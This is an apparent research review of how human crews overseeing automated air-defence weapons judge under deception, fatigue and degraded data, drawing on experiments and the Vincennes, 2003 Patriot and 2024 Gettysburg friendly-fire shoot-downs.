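A longer deception gives operators more chances to detect it. If an operator had an independent 25% chance of spotting each false item, the chance of spotting at least one of ten would be about 94%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an operator who accepts the first false position has less reason to question a second that agrees with it. After several weeks, the operator may be comparing new data with a "normal" pattern that the enemy created.

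Trust also changes over weeks, which short sessions cannot capture. Daly describes earlier research in which people's trust in a machine dropped when they saw an error and then gradually recovered. A crew that uncovers one deception may be careful for a while and then relax, and an enemy could wait for that. A crew that has been warned but has found nothing may also relax, as Craig's account of the vigilance decrement would predict.

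Keeping operators suspicious would cause many false alarms. If an operator checked 50 genuine drone positions a day and made errors at the same rate as the Duke participants, they would wrongly send home about eight drones a day, or 56 a week. If one real attack occurred that week, they would have a 78% chance of recognising it. Commanders would probably tell the operator to check less often long before the week ended.

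No experiment reviewed here followed an unwarned crew through weeks of deception by an enemy that adapted to what the crew checked. Operational records are a poor substitute because crews cannot report deceptions they never discover. Investigators who count only the deceptions that crews caught will overestimate how often crews catch them.

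## What happens to judgement when a false or unclear picture lasts for hours or days?

An operator who accepts one false report has less reason to question the next. Over hours or days, the operator can become more certain of that first belief, while also getting more tired and deciding, rightly or wrongly, which sources to trust. Researchers have mostly studied these changes separately. Few of their participants were weapon operators, and few of their experiments involved deliberate deception.

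### Early beliefs

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave US Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked where the enemy was most likely to attack. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the design. The analysts worked in pairs, chose among three routes and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 intelligence reports each. In each round, three supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

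The analysts tended to become more confident whichever route they had chosen, although the evidence was too evenly balanced to justify this. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight than a supporting one. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted them.

An operator who knows that the enemy uses deception can easily dismiss a true report as deception when it contradicts a false belief the operator already holds. A general warning about deception could therefore help sustain a deception that has already succeeded.

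A modest bias of this kind can add up. Suppose an analyst thinks one of two routes is 60% likely, and each supporting report should double the odds while each contrary report should halve them. Three reports on each side should leave the analyst at 60%. If the analyst gives contrary reports half their proper weight, so that it takes two of them to halve the odds, confidence rises to 81% after these six reports, 92% after twelve and 97% after eighteen, provided the reports stay evenly split.

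Cheikes and colleagues repeated the study with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. In one sitting of up to two hours, participants read 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. They divided 100 points among three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a sailor had planted a device. The early evidence favoured ramming and sabotage. The researchers judged that, by the end, friction had the best ratio of supporting to contrary evidence.

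On average, participants gave ramming about 40 points after both the first and last rounds, and friction rose only from 27 to 30. Cheikes and colleagues consider this a weak sign that first impressions stuck, because participants sometimes disagreed with them about how much the evidence was worth.

The evidence was clearer in how people rated each new item. The more confident participants were in an explanation, the more strongly they rated later evidence for it (r = 0.39). This correlation was weaker among people with experience as analysts (about 0.23, against 0.47 for the others). Participants read evidence as pointing the opposite way in only 14 of 984 ratings. However, the correlation could also arise if people with relevant background knowledge, say of static electricity, were confident from the start and rated the evidence accordingly.

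If operators behave in the same way, one who has decided that a track is hostile will still recognise a friendly IFF reply as evidence against that, but will give it too little weight. Testing whether operators can read each cue correctly would not reveal the problem.

*Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) tested Patriot officers in the simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, to see whether the order of information affected their decisions. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified aircraft differently and took different engagement actions. Adelman reports in a talk on this research, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, that the effect also appeared in two-person teams, so adding a second person does not necessarily remove it.

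Adelman found that people give more weight to the latest information unless they can explain it away, in which case they favour the early information. For example, a crew that has seen an aircraft keep to a friendly corridor might blame bad weather for a later turn towards the battery. The crew would find it harder to think of an innocent reason for the aircraft to start jamming the battery's radar.

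Most laboratory studies of the order in which people receive evidence have found that the latest evidence influences judgement most, but Cheikes and colleagues point out that these studies used very few pieces of evidence. Early beliefs may matter more in a long operation, where people have built up an account of events into which they can fit a contrary report. Deception probably strengthens this effect, because people can explain away almost anything as what the enemy wants them to think.

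### An unclear picture

A crew that is confident in a false belief has no reason to wait, so it is likely to make its mistake quickly, whereas an unclear picture tends to cause delay. The best evidence comes from *Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions* (Feher, Callan and colleagues, 1990), which reports four simulator experiments with experienced US naval officers. Each experiment involved 12 to 32 officers, who completed three to five runs in half a day.

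The officers defended two aircraft carriers and their escorts against a large raid of bombers. Each run compressed two hours of battle into 50 minutes. The officers' most important decision was when to launch interceptor aircraft, because a late launch let the bombers get closer. In three of the experiments, the researchers cut the data link and voice circuits at intervals, as jamming or equipment failure might.

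Officers launched later when their data were interrupted. In the fourth experiment, two officers shared the defence. With full communications and a raid spread evenly across their sectors, they had launched 83% of their interceptors by the 60th minute of simulated time. With an uneven raid, they had launched 67% by then when they lost contact with each other and 62% when they lost contact with their superior. The uneven raid was also harder, so these figures do not isolate the effect of lost communications. Officers in the first experiment launched too late even with complete and accurate information, so interruptions worsened a delay that already existed.

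In the third experiment, the researchers added false information about where the main part of the raid was. It had no significant effect on performance, possibly because officers tended to wait until they could see the threat on radar, so a false report had little chance to change what they did. This is somewhat reassuring about planted reports, but not about false radar tracks, which would have given the officers the confirmation they were waiting for.

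These officers rarely looked for more information when the picture was unclear. Most concentrated on one map display even when it was out of date, and neglected other sources. They also tended to disregard contradictory information. Most did not realise how much the interruptions were hurting their performance, and they kept launching late even after several runs had ended in much the same way.

The Air Force officers in Gay and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, searched for more information during attacks that their software had missed. They may have done so because something looked wrong. A map that has stopped updating can look normal, so an operator may not notice the uncertainty or try to resolve it.

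Waiting was a mistake in Feher and colleagues' scenario partly because it assumed open war and a raid that was certain to come. The same caution could save an airliner in a crisis short of war. The officers were directing piloted aircraft, so the study cannot show how long someone would hesitate before stopping an automatic weapon.

### Sleep loss and changed circumstances

If a false picture lasts for days, the people looking at it will probably lose sleep. The review *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* reports that short-term sleep loss leaves people able to do complex rule-based tasks, but impairs decisions that involve the unexpected or require them to revise a plan. An overseer who discovers a deception has to make both kinds of decision.

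*Feedback Blunting* (2015), by the psychologist Paul Whitney and his colleagues at Washington State University, tested how sleep loss affects such revision. Twenty-six adults lived in a laboratory for six days and nights, and half of them went 62 hours without sleep. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. They earned pretend money for responding to "go" numbers and lost it for mistakes. Once they had started to learn which numbers were which, the researchers reversed the rule without telling them.

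According to Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40.

Sleep-deprived people showed a weaker skin response, a sign of emotional reaction, when they learned whether they had been right. Whitney and colleagues suggest that a tired person may notice an error but be less influenced by it than usual when making the next choice. Lapses of attention did not explain the failure, and sleep loss did not significantly affect performance on a separate working memory test. The sleep-deprived group also had trouble learning the original rule, so the problem seems to extend to learning from feedback in general.

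A crew could face a similar reversal if an enemy began flying in a friendly corridor, so a cue that had meant "friendly" all week now meant "hostile". The crew would probably get much less feedback than Whitney's participants, who learned the result of every choice. An operator who lets an aircraft pass may never find out what it was.

Partial sleep loss has had mixed effects. Lim, Bennett and Drummond (2025), in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, tested 36 adults after a week with nine hours in bed each night and after a week with five. Participants chose repeatedly between two islands. One gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds had a 10% chance of switching on each turn. Short nights made people's choices more random and more sensitive to rewards, but no less accurate overall.

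Lim and colleagues' participants slept for part of every night, while Whitney's went two nights without sleep. Lim's participants also knew that the islands could swap. Either difference could explain why Lim's participants coped better. If expecting a change helped them, a tired crew might also cope better when it knows that familiar cues can change their meaning.

Lim and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which sleep-deprived people gave new evidence less weight and relied more on what they had been told about the odds beforehand. This would make a false first impression last longer. But participants got no feedback and each trial was independent of the last, so the experiments did not measure how a belief changes over a series of events.

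Field studies of soldiers are more realistic, but they mix sleep loss with cold, hunger and physical exhaustion. Haslam, in *The Military Performance of Soldiers in Continuous Operations*, reports a planned nine-day exercise in which 68 British paratroopers defended positions on open moorland in northern England. One platoon had no scheduled sleep, another had an hour and a half in every 24, and a third had three hours. Observers thought the platoon with no scheduled sleep had stopped being effective by the third day, and all its soldiers had dropped out after four nights. The exercise was completed by 48% of the soldiers allowed an hour and a half of sleep and 91% of those allowed three hours.

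The soldiers took two shooting tests. In one, nine targets appeared for five seconds each at unpredictable times over 20 minutes, and the soldiers hit fewer of them as they lost sleep. In the other, they fired at a fixed mark in their own time, and their shots stayed as close together as before. They could still shoot as steadily, but were worse at watching for targets. A weapon operator might work the launch controls smoothly on the third day while paying much less attention to the tracks, and a commander who judged the operator by drills would not notice.

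Scores on most of the mental tests, which included coding messages, plotting maps and logical reasoning, fell over the first four days. They rose after a night in camp, where the soldiers were warm and dry but slept no longer than their schedules allowed. This suggests that discomfort and low morale had caused part of the decline. Brain recordings showed that some soldiers dozed outside their scheduled sleep, so they had lost less sleep than the researchers intended.

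Reasoning may be the slowest mental ability to recover after sustained operations. *Sustained Military Operations and Cognitive Performance* (Vrijkotte, Roelands and colleagues, 2016) reviewed seven studies of soldiers with little or no chance to rest. Vigilance, reaction time and working memory worsened within hours but recovered quickly, while reasoning needed more recovery time than the operations allowed. The review cannot establish a precise timetable because the studies used different tests and conditions, and some of the longer ones may have allowed more sleep.

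A short sleep does not fully restore judgement. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026), Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues kept 40 volunteers awake for 40 hours, then gave them three hours in bed. The volunteers still made more errors than before the sleep loss, and they took in information more slowly on the hardest task. They recovered fully after eight hours in bed the following night.

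Tired officers may also fall back on rules. In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid gave 71 Norwegian officer cadets five moral dilemmas, once when rested and once when short of sleep. Sleep loss severely impaired their ability to reason from moral principles. Sleep Education (2010) describes the cadets as more likely to go "by the book" after five nights of poor sleep.

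Following the rules could lead a Patriot crew to fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons free, but would usually mean holding fire under weapons hold. If tired crews do rely more on standing orders, fatigue gives those orders more influence while making crews less able to question them. However, the cadets answered written dilemmas, and the study did not test how they would respond to an ambiguous track.

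### Trust after repeated failures

Operators who see a source fail should trust it less, but how much less depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose an operator thinks that a source is 90% likely to be sound. A sound source gets 10% of its reports wrong, and one that an enemy has tampered with gets 50% wrong. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each failed report:

odds that the source is sound = previous odds × P(failure if sound) ÷ P(failure if tampered with)

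The odds start at 9 to 1, and each independent failure multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or one-fifth. But several reports can fail for the same reason, such as a wrong clock setting that affects every position. If the reports can only fail together, the second and third failures add no information.

| Failed reports | Chance the source is sound, if failures are independent | Chance the source is sound, if reports can only fail together |
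|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 26% | 64% |
| 3 | 7% | 64% |

An operator who wrongly treats three linked failures as independent will therefore abandon a source that is still more likely than not to be sound. Even a possible link makes a large difference. If there is a 50% chance that the three failures share a cause, and they are otherwise independent, the source is still 59% likely to be sound. This is close to the 64% for failures known to share a cause, because three failures together are much more likely to come from one shared cause than from three separate ones.

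The same mistake can create too much trust. In this example, each correct report multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Five reports that agree should raise the operator's confidence from 90% to 99.4% if they are independent, but only to about 94% if they all repeat one observation. An enemy who feeds one false signal into several displays benefits when the operator treats each display as independent evidence.

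The example also shows why trust can reasonably fall faster than it returns. After three independent failures, the source would need nine correct reports in a row to get back above 90%, so an operator may be right to remain wary after five or six.

Counting a source's failures reveals tampering only if the tampering makes the source less accurate overall. An enemy could leave 90% of reports correct and falsify only those about one flight corridor. The source's overall record would then look the same as that of a sound source, and the operator would have to notice which reports were wrong.

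Real operators may not notice a change in reliability. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), 22 US Army drone operators used a simulated target-detection aid and had to verify each of its alerts. The aid was 90% accurate for some operators and 70% accurate for others. The researchers wanted to create a clear difference in trust between the two groups, but the difference was too small for their purpose.

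This may be due as much to the evidence as to the operators. An ideal observer might know that the aid is one of these two kinds and start out 90% sure that it is the better one. If it is actually the worse one, the observer would need roughly 30 checked alerts, on average, to become 90% sure of that. In a quiet sector, that many could take weeks.

The most tired operators in the study trusted the accurate aid more, and the inaccurate one less, than their more rested colleagues did. Fatigue may make people judge a machine more extremely, but the pattern could easily be chance, because splitting 22 people across two levels of accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average.

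Wilson and colleagues also cite research in which people lost trust when automation failed on a target they considered easy. An obvious mistake may therefore damage trust more than a subtle one, even if the subtle mistake is more dangerous.

It is unclear whether weeks of unreliable information would leave operators distrusting everything or accepting everything. Short experiments have produced both. Many students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment ignored nearly all of their unreliable alarms, while busy participants in Daly's followed most of the advice from software they distrusted. This may be because the students could ignore an alarm and get on with their other work, but Daly's participants had to give every order by hand if they did without the software.

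### Several days of deception

None of these experiments combined long duration, active deception and the supervision of automation. Feher and colleagues gave experienced commanders false information, but each run lasted only 50 minutes. Whitney's participants stayed awake for 62 hours, but they faced a simple rule change and no opponent who adapted to them. Wilson and colleagues' operators supervised automation, but no enemy had caused its errors.

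Together, these findings suggest that a crew that formed a false belief early and has since lost sleep will probably be slow to give it up, because both early belief and sleep loss can reduce the weight people give to new evidence. The danger is likely to be greatest when a familiar pattern suddenly means something different.

The size of the combined effect is much harder to predict. Early belief and sleep loss might affect the same step in a person's reasoning, so having both could be little worse than having one. They might also affect different steps, so that a tired operator misses the few contrary reports that a rested one would have taken seriously. Sleep loss could sometimes weaken a false belief, since Lim and colleagues found that it made choices more random. Adding up the losses measured in separate experiments would therefore give an error rate that looks precise but has no good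 basis.

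## What went wrong when the Vincennes and Patriot crews shot down the wrong aircraft?

In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Equipment faults, ambiguous signals and their own expectations led the crews to misidentify the aircraft. No enemy deceived them, so the cases bear on deception only by analogy. They are still the best-documented errors by people overseeing highly automated weapons.

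### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military jets. About seven minutes later, Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed everyone on board.

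The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately from take-off until the missiles hit.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Mode III, which airliners and military aircraft both use | Mode II, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
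| Altitude when the captain ordered the shot | About 12,400 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside the airline corridor | Turning into an attack position |

The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a naval battle in April, and Iran had moved F-14s there on 25 June. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. As Flight 655 climbed, one of the ship's guns jammed, and Vincennes turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off desks in the combat information centre.

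The Vincennes crew's false identification of the airliner began with a single transponder reading. The operator who identified aircraft selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and saw the F-14 code. But the equipment picked up replies from only one area, which had to be moved by hand, and the operator left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions.

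The operator had checked an airline timetable but still announced a possible F-14. A colleague then put that label on the large screens. One officer jumped up and suggested the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members saw the same track and judged it to be an airliner. They said they had told their ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember being told.

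### A descent that never happened

Rogers heard correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then an operator began to report, more and more urgently, that it was descending. Nobody has fully explained why. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. Fogarty's team also thought the operator might have read out the range, which was falling, instead of the altitude.

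In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) reports another possible reconstruction, in which the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, but Aegis switched it to 4131, the number Sides was using. 4474 was then reassigned to a US aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who looked up that number would have received that aircraft's data.

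The tapes partly support this idea. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. At that time the number referred to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported. But the 7,800 feet the crew reported matches the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit, and the reported speed might come from the same moments. Some of what the crew remembered as reasons for firing may therefore have come from after the shot.

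Captain Rogers had no easy way to catch the error. His large screens could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a smaller console display and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had such a display at his seat but passed on the report without checking it, later explaining that he "reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers had brought this experienced officer to sit beside him and left a less experienced one in the post that should have provided a second check.

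Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently or picked it up from the first operator over their headsets.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the outcome. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. The timeline partly supports both. Before he heard of any descent, Rogers had announced that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, which fits Crowe's view. But he held fire when it reached that distance, so a later report could have tipped the decision, as Crist thought.

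### Signs that fit an airliner too

Several of the signs that Rogers relied on were weak evidence of an attack. The aircraft was flying straight towards the ship, but Vincennes was only a mile from the centre of the airline route. The aircraft also did not answer warnings, but US commanders had told ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. Some of the warnings on that frequency were also addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Vincennes sent warnings on the civilian distress frequency too, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen. If an airliner and an attacker are equally likely to produce a sign, seeing it does not make an attack more likely, even when several such signs appear together.

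Experience may also have misled US crews, because aircraft that seemed suspicious enough to challenge by radio had nearly always turned out to be military. In the month before the shoot-down, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

The false account of the aircraft's flight persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after the investigation. It did promise changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied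 to U.S. Errors*.

### The Tornado

In the Patriot cases, the software misidentified the aircraft and the crews accepted the result. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of a Tornado on 23 March 2003, local time, as it returned to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide what to do. It queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

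The Patriot software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover many types from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land matched the definition. The crew also saw little of the wider air picture. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

Two IFF modes could have identified the Tornado. Its encrypted mode was not working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen had a procedure for flying without IFF but could not use it because they did not know about the fault. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's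 whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have replied even if the battery had loaded the codes.

The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known this, and if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. How long they should have waited depended on how likely a missile attack was, but their training had covered generic threats rather than the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise false alarms.

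### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any shot. Hawley describes how this failed about a week later, when radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the supposed target, the missile switched on its own seeker and found an F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that it killed the pilot, Nathan White, who was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

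The tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, and he doubts the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. An IFF query would not have helped much, because no aircraft was at the false track's position to answer it.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came. He reports in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement and replaces the makeshift use of standby.

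It is less clear which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was using. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. This probably refers to the Tornado, since the F/A-18 engagement was automatic. If so, the Tornado crew was in the loop and approved a wrong target, while the F/A-18 crew was on the loop and failed because someone did not realise that the weapon was about to fire.

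### How often Patriot was wrong

The two shoot-downs killed three people. Hawley counts them among 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war, or 18%; the other nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Patriot did not fire in that incident, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of wrongful shots.

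Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable rate. If they were a random sample of Patriot's engagements in similar conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of wrongful shots would be about 2% to 52%. The 18% is the share of engagements that were mistakes, not the chance that a friendly aircraft near a battery would be hit. Two mistakes made up a large share because Patriot engaged only nine real missiles.

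### Vigilance, trust and training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shoot-downs. He was concerned about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email, he described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Poor vigilance only partly explains the Tornado case. The crew noticed the track, queried it and acted within a minute, but they missed a rare signal, the software's mistake. Unwarranted trust in the software is a better explanation, because the crew fired with little to go on besides its label and the lack of an IFF reply. People in automation bias experiments behave similarly, although those participants had not spent months learning to trust their software.

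Hawley argues that the Army taught its crews this trust. After using Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army was very confident in the system's automatic mode. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. It taught them to react quickly and rely on the system, mostly through fixed drills that qualified them for duty. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised these drills and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The Army also moved soldiers to new jobs before they had become experts, which research suggests takes several years.

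On this account, the Patriot crews did what the Army had prepared them to do. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone has to press the button, because the crew cannot tell when not to fire.

He had warned about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his diagnosis is not just hindsight. Similar errors kept appearing in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. But no better-trained crew faced the same tracks in 2003, so we cannot tell from the shoot-downs how many mistakes more training would have prevented. A later Army project tried out such training more directly.

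### Flaws built in years earlier

Ding traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot cases to how the US military buys software. In this "waterfall" model, the military fixes its requirements first, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Users mostly try the system near the end, when changes are expensive, so they may have to work with a confusing display or a known fault.

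For Aegis, the main evidence is that the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed the system, had used similar equipment in combat. He argued for such a display in the 1970s, but his bosses did not adopt it. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then met the developers for only a few hours. Ding also cites a government audit, based on interviews from before the shoot-down, which found that Aegis tests had been unrealistic.

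The evidence indicates that people knew about Patriot's faults. Training exercises had revealed problems with its identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Tests had also shown that the software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected this nor taught crews about it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote in 2005 that it was puzzled nobody had properly fixed the IFF.

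Ding's theory best explains why these hazards existed before any crew began operating the systems. It could also explain the manually adjusted transponder equipment that misled the operator on Vincennes, although Ding does not use that example. Hawley's account better explains why people accepted what they were told, and why a tactical director could give an order without understanding its effect. Neither explains the Tornado's IFF fault. The F/A-18 case fits Ding's theory least well, as he accepts, because the false track came from a hard-to-foresee interaction between radars.

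The two accounts disagree most about whether better crews would have helped. Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. But the British inquiry found that waiting, or seeing the wider air picture, would probably have saved the Tornado. On Vincennes, one look at a nearby console would have shown that the airliner was climbing. In the F/A-18 case, either a director who knew the firing mode or a display that warned of an immediate launch might have prevented the shootdown.

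Ding and Hawley both blame the developers of Patriot, but Ding's evidence is not independent because he relies heavily on Hawley. Nobody can rerun the Vincennes engagement with the display that Jaffe wanted. But Ding makes a fair point about where investigators look. An inquiry that starts with the crew's last seven minutes will tend to find the crew's mistakes. The official report on Vincennes refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

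### Two ways to divide the work

CSET concludes that the Army tended to rely on Patriot's automation, while the Navy tended to rely on people to operate Aegis, which has similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 told crews to use Patriot's automatic engagement mode by default. The Navy had several trained sailors help identify a track even when Aegis could do it alone, and its training material warned that equipment such as IFF could fail.

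The Patriot crews trusted their software when it misidentified aircraft, while the Vincennes crew believed one another's mistaken reports over correct data from Aegis. Fogarty's team thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

However, CSET overstates what Aegis did when it writes that the system identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis recorded a transponder code and a climb, both consistent with an airliner, but it could not determine the type of aircraft. Under the standing orders, any track coming from Iran began as "unknown assumed enemy". Even if Rogers had trusted the display completely, he would still have had to decide what the aircraft was.

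Some of the evidence about the Navy also comes from a 1991 training manual, so that evidence may partly reflect lessons from Vincennes. Under the same manual, crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. Distrusting the equipment therefore did not necessarily make crews slower to fire. Three shoot-downs over 15 years cannot show which service's approach is safer.

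### Expecting a disguise

Flight 655 involved no deception, but the Vincennes crew had reason to fear that an attacker might pose as an airliner. According to their orders, the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. Iranian military aircraft had been seen using civilian transponder modes and sometimes following airline routes. Crowe later defended the decision to fire partly by arguing that an attacker might fly in an airline corridor to confuse its target.

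If a crew takes this reasoning too far, nothing an airliner does can show that it is civilian. The crew can explain away keeping to the corridor, climbing steadily and sending a civilian code as what a clever attacker would do. The intelligence analysts described earlier made a similar mistake when they sometimes decided that the enemy had planted reports they disagreed with.

Such signs are still useful evidence, though weaker, when an attacker might be posing as an airliner. Suppose all airliners send a certain code and half of attackers copy it. Seeing the code should still double the odds that the aircraft is an airliner. An enemy that wanted a crew to shoot down an airliner might not need to falsify any data if it could persuade the crew to ignore such signs.

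## What have the wars since 2023 shown about overseers under pressure?

Since late 2023, US crews have defended themselves against real missiles and drones far more often than the Vincennes and Patriot crews did. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times by December 2024, according to Marine Corps Times. During one of these battles, a US cruiser shot down a jet from its own strike group. In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily redacted report of its investigation, which shows how the cruiser's crew misjudged friendly aircraft after hours under attack.

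### The Gettysburg shoot-down

USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, directed air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The strike group had entered the Red Sea about a week before the shoot-down, according to the investigation cited in Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. Gettysburg followed on 18 December 2024.

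On the evening of 21 December, Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strike. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that people in the ship's combat information center, where the crew runs a battle, did not understand the timing of the strike, how the jets would return or how the Houthis might respond.

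The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and the strike group spent several hours defending itself. It shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt for incoming drones and missiles. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him, and he called his superiors to object.

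By then the crew had lost much of the information it normally used to recognise friendly aircraft. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had been getting worse for weeks and failed completely from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT. The ship's IFF equipment also had intermittent faults. Investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said the crew's display sometimes showed old IFF data and sometimes omitted replies in the encrypted mode that only friendly aircraft can use.

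Other problems arose as the jets flew home. The radar malfunctioned on an E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that monitors the sky for the whole group. Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed on its deck, and restored it only shortly before firing. A new watch was also taking over in the combat information center.

Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles. At 11:25 p.m. GMT, early on 22 December local time, the crew fired at an F/A-18F that was approaching the carrier after refuelling other aircraft. The jet's two aviators thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it destroyed the jet.

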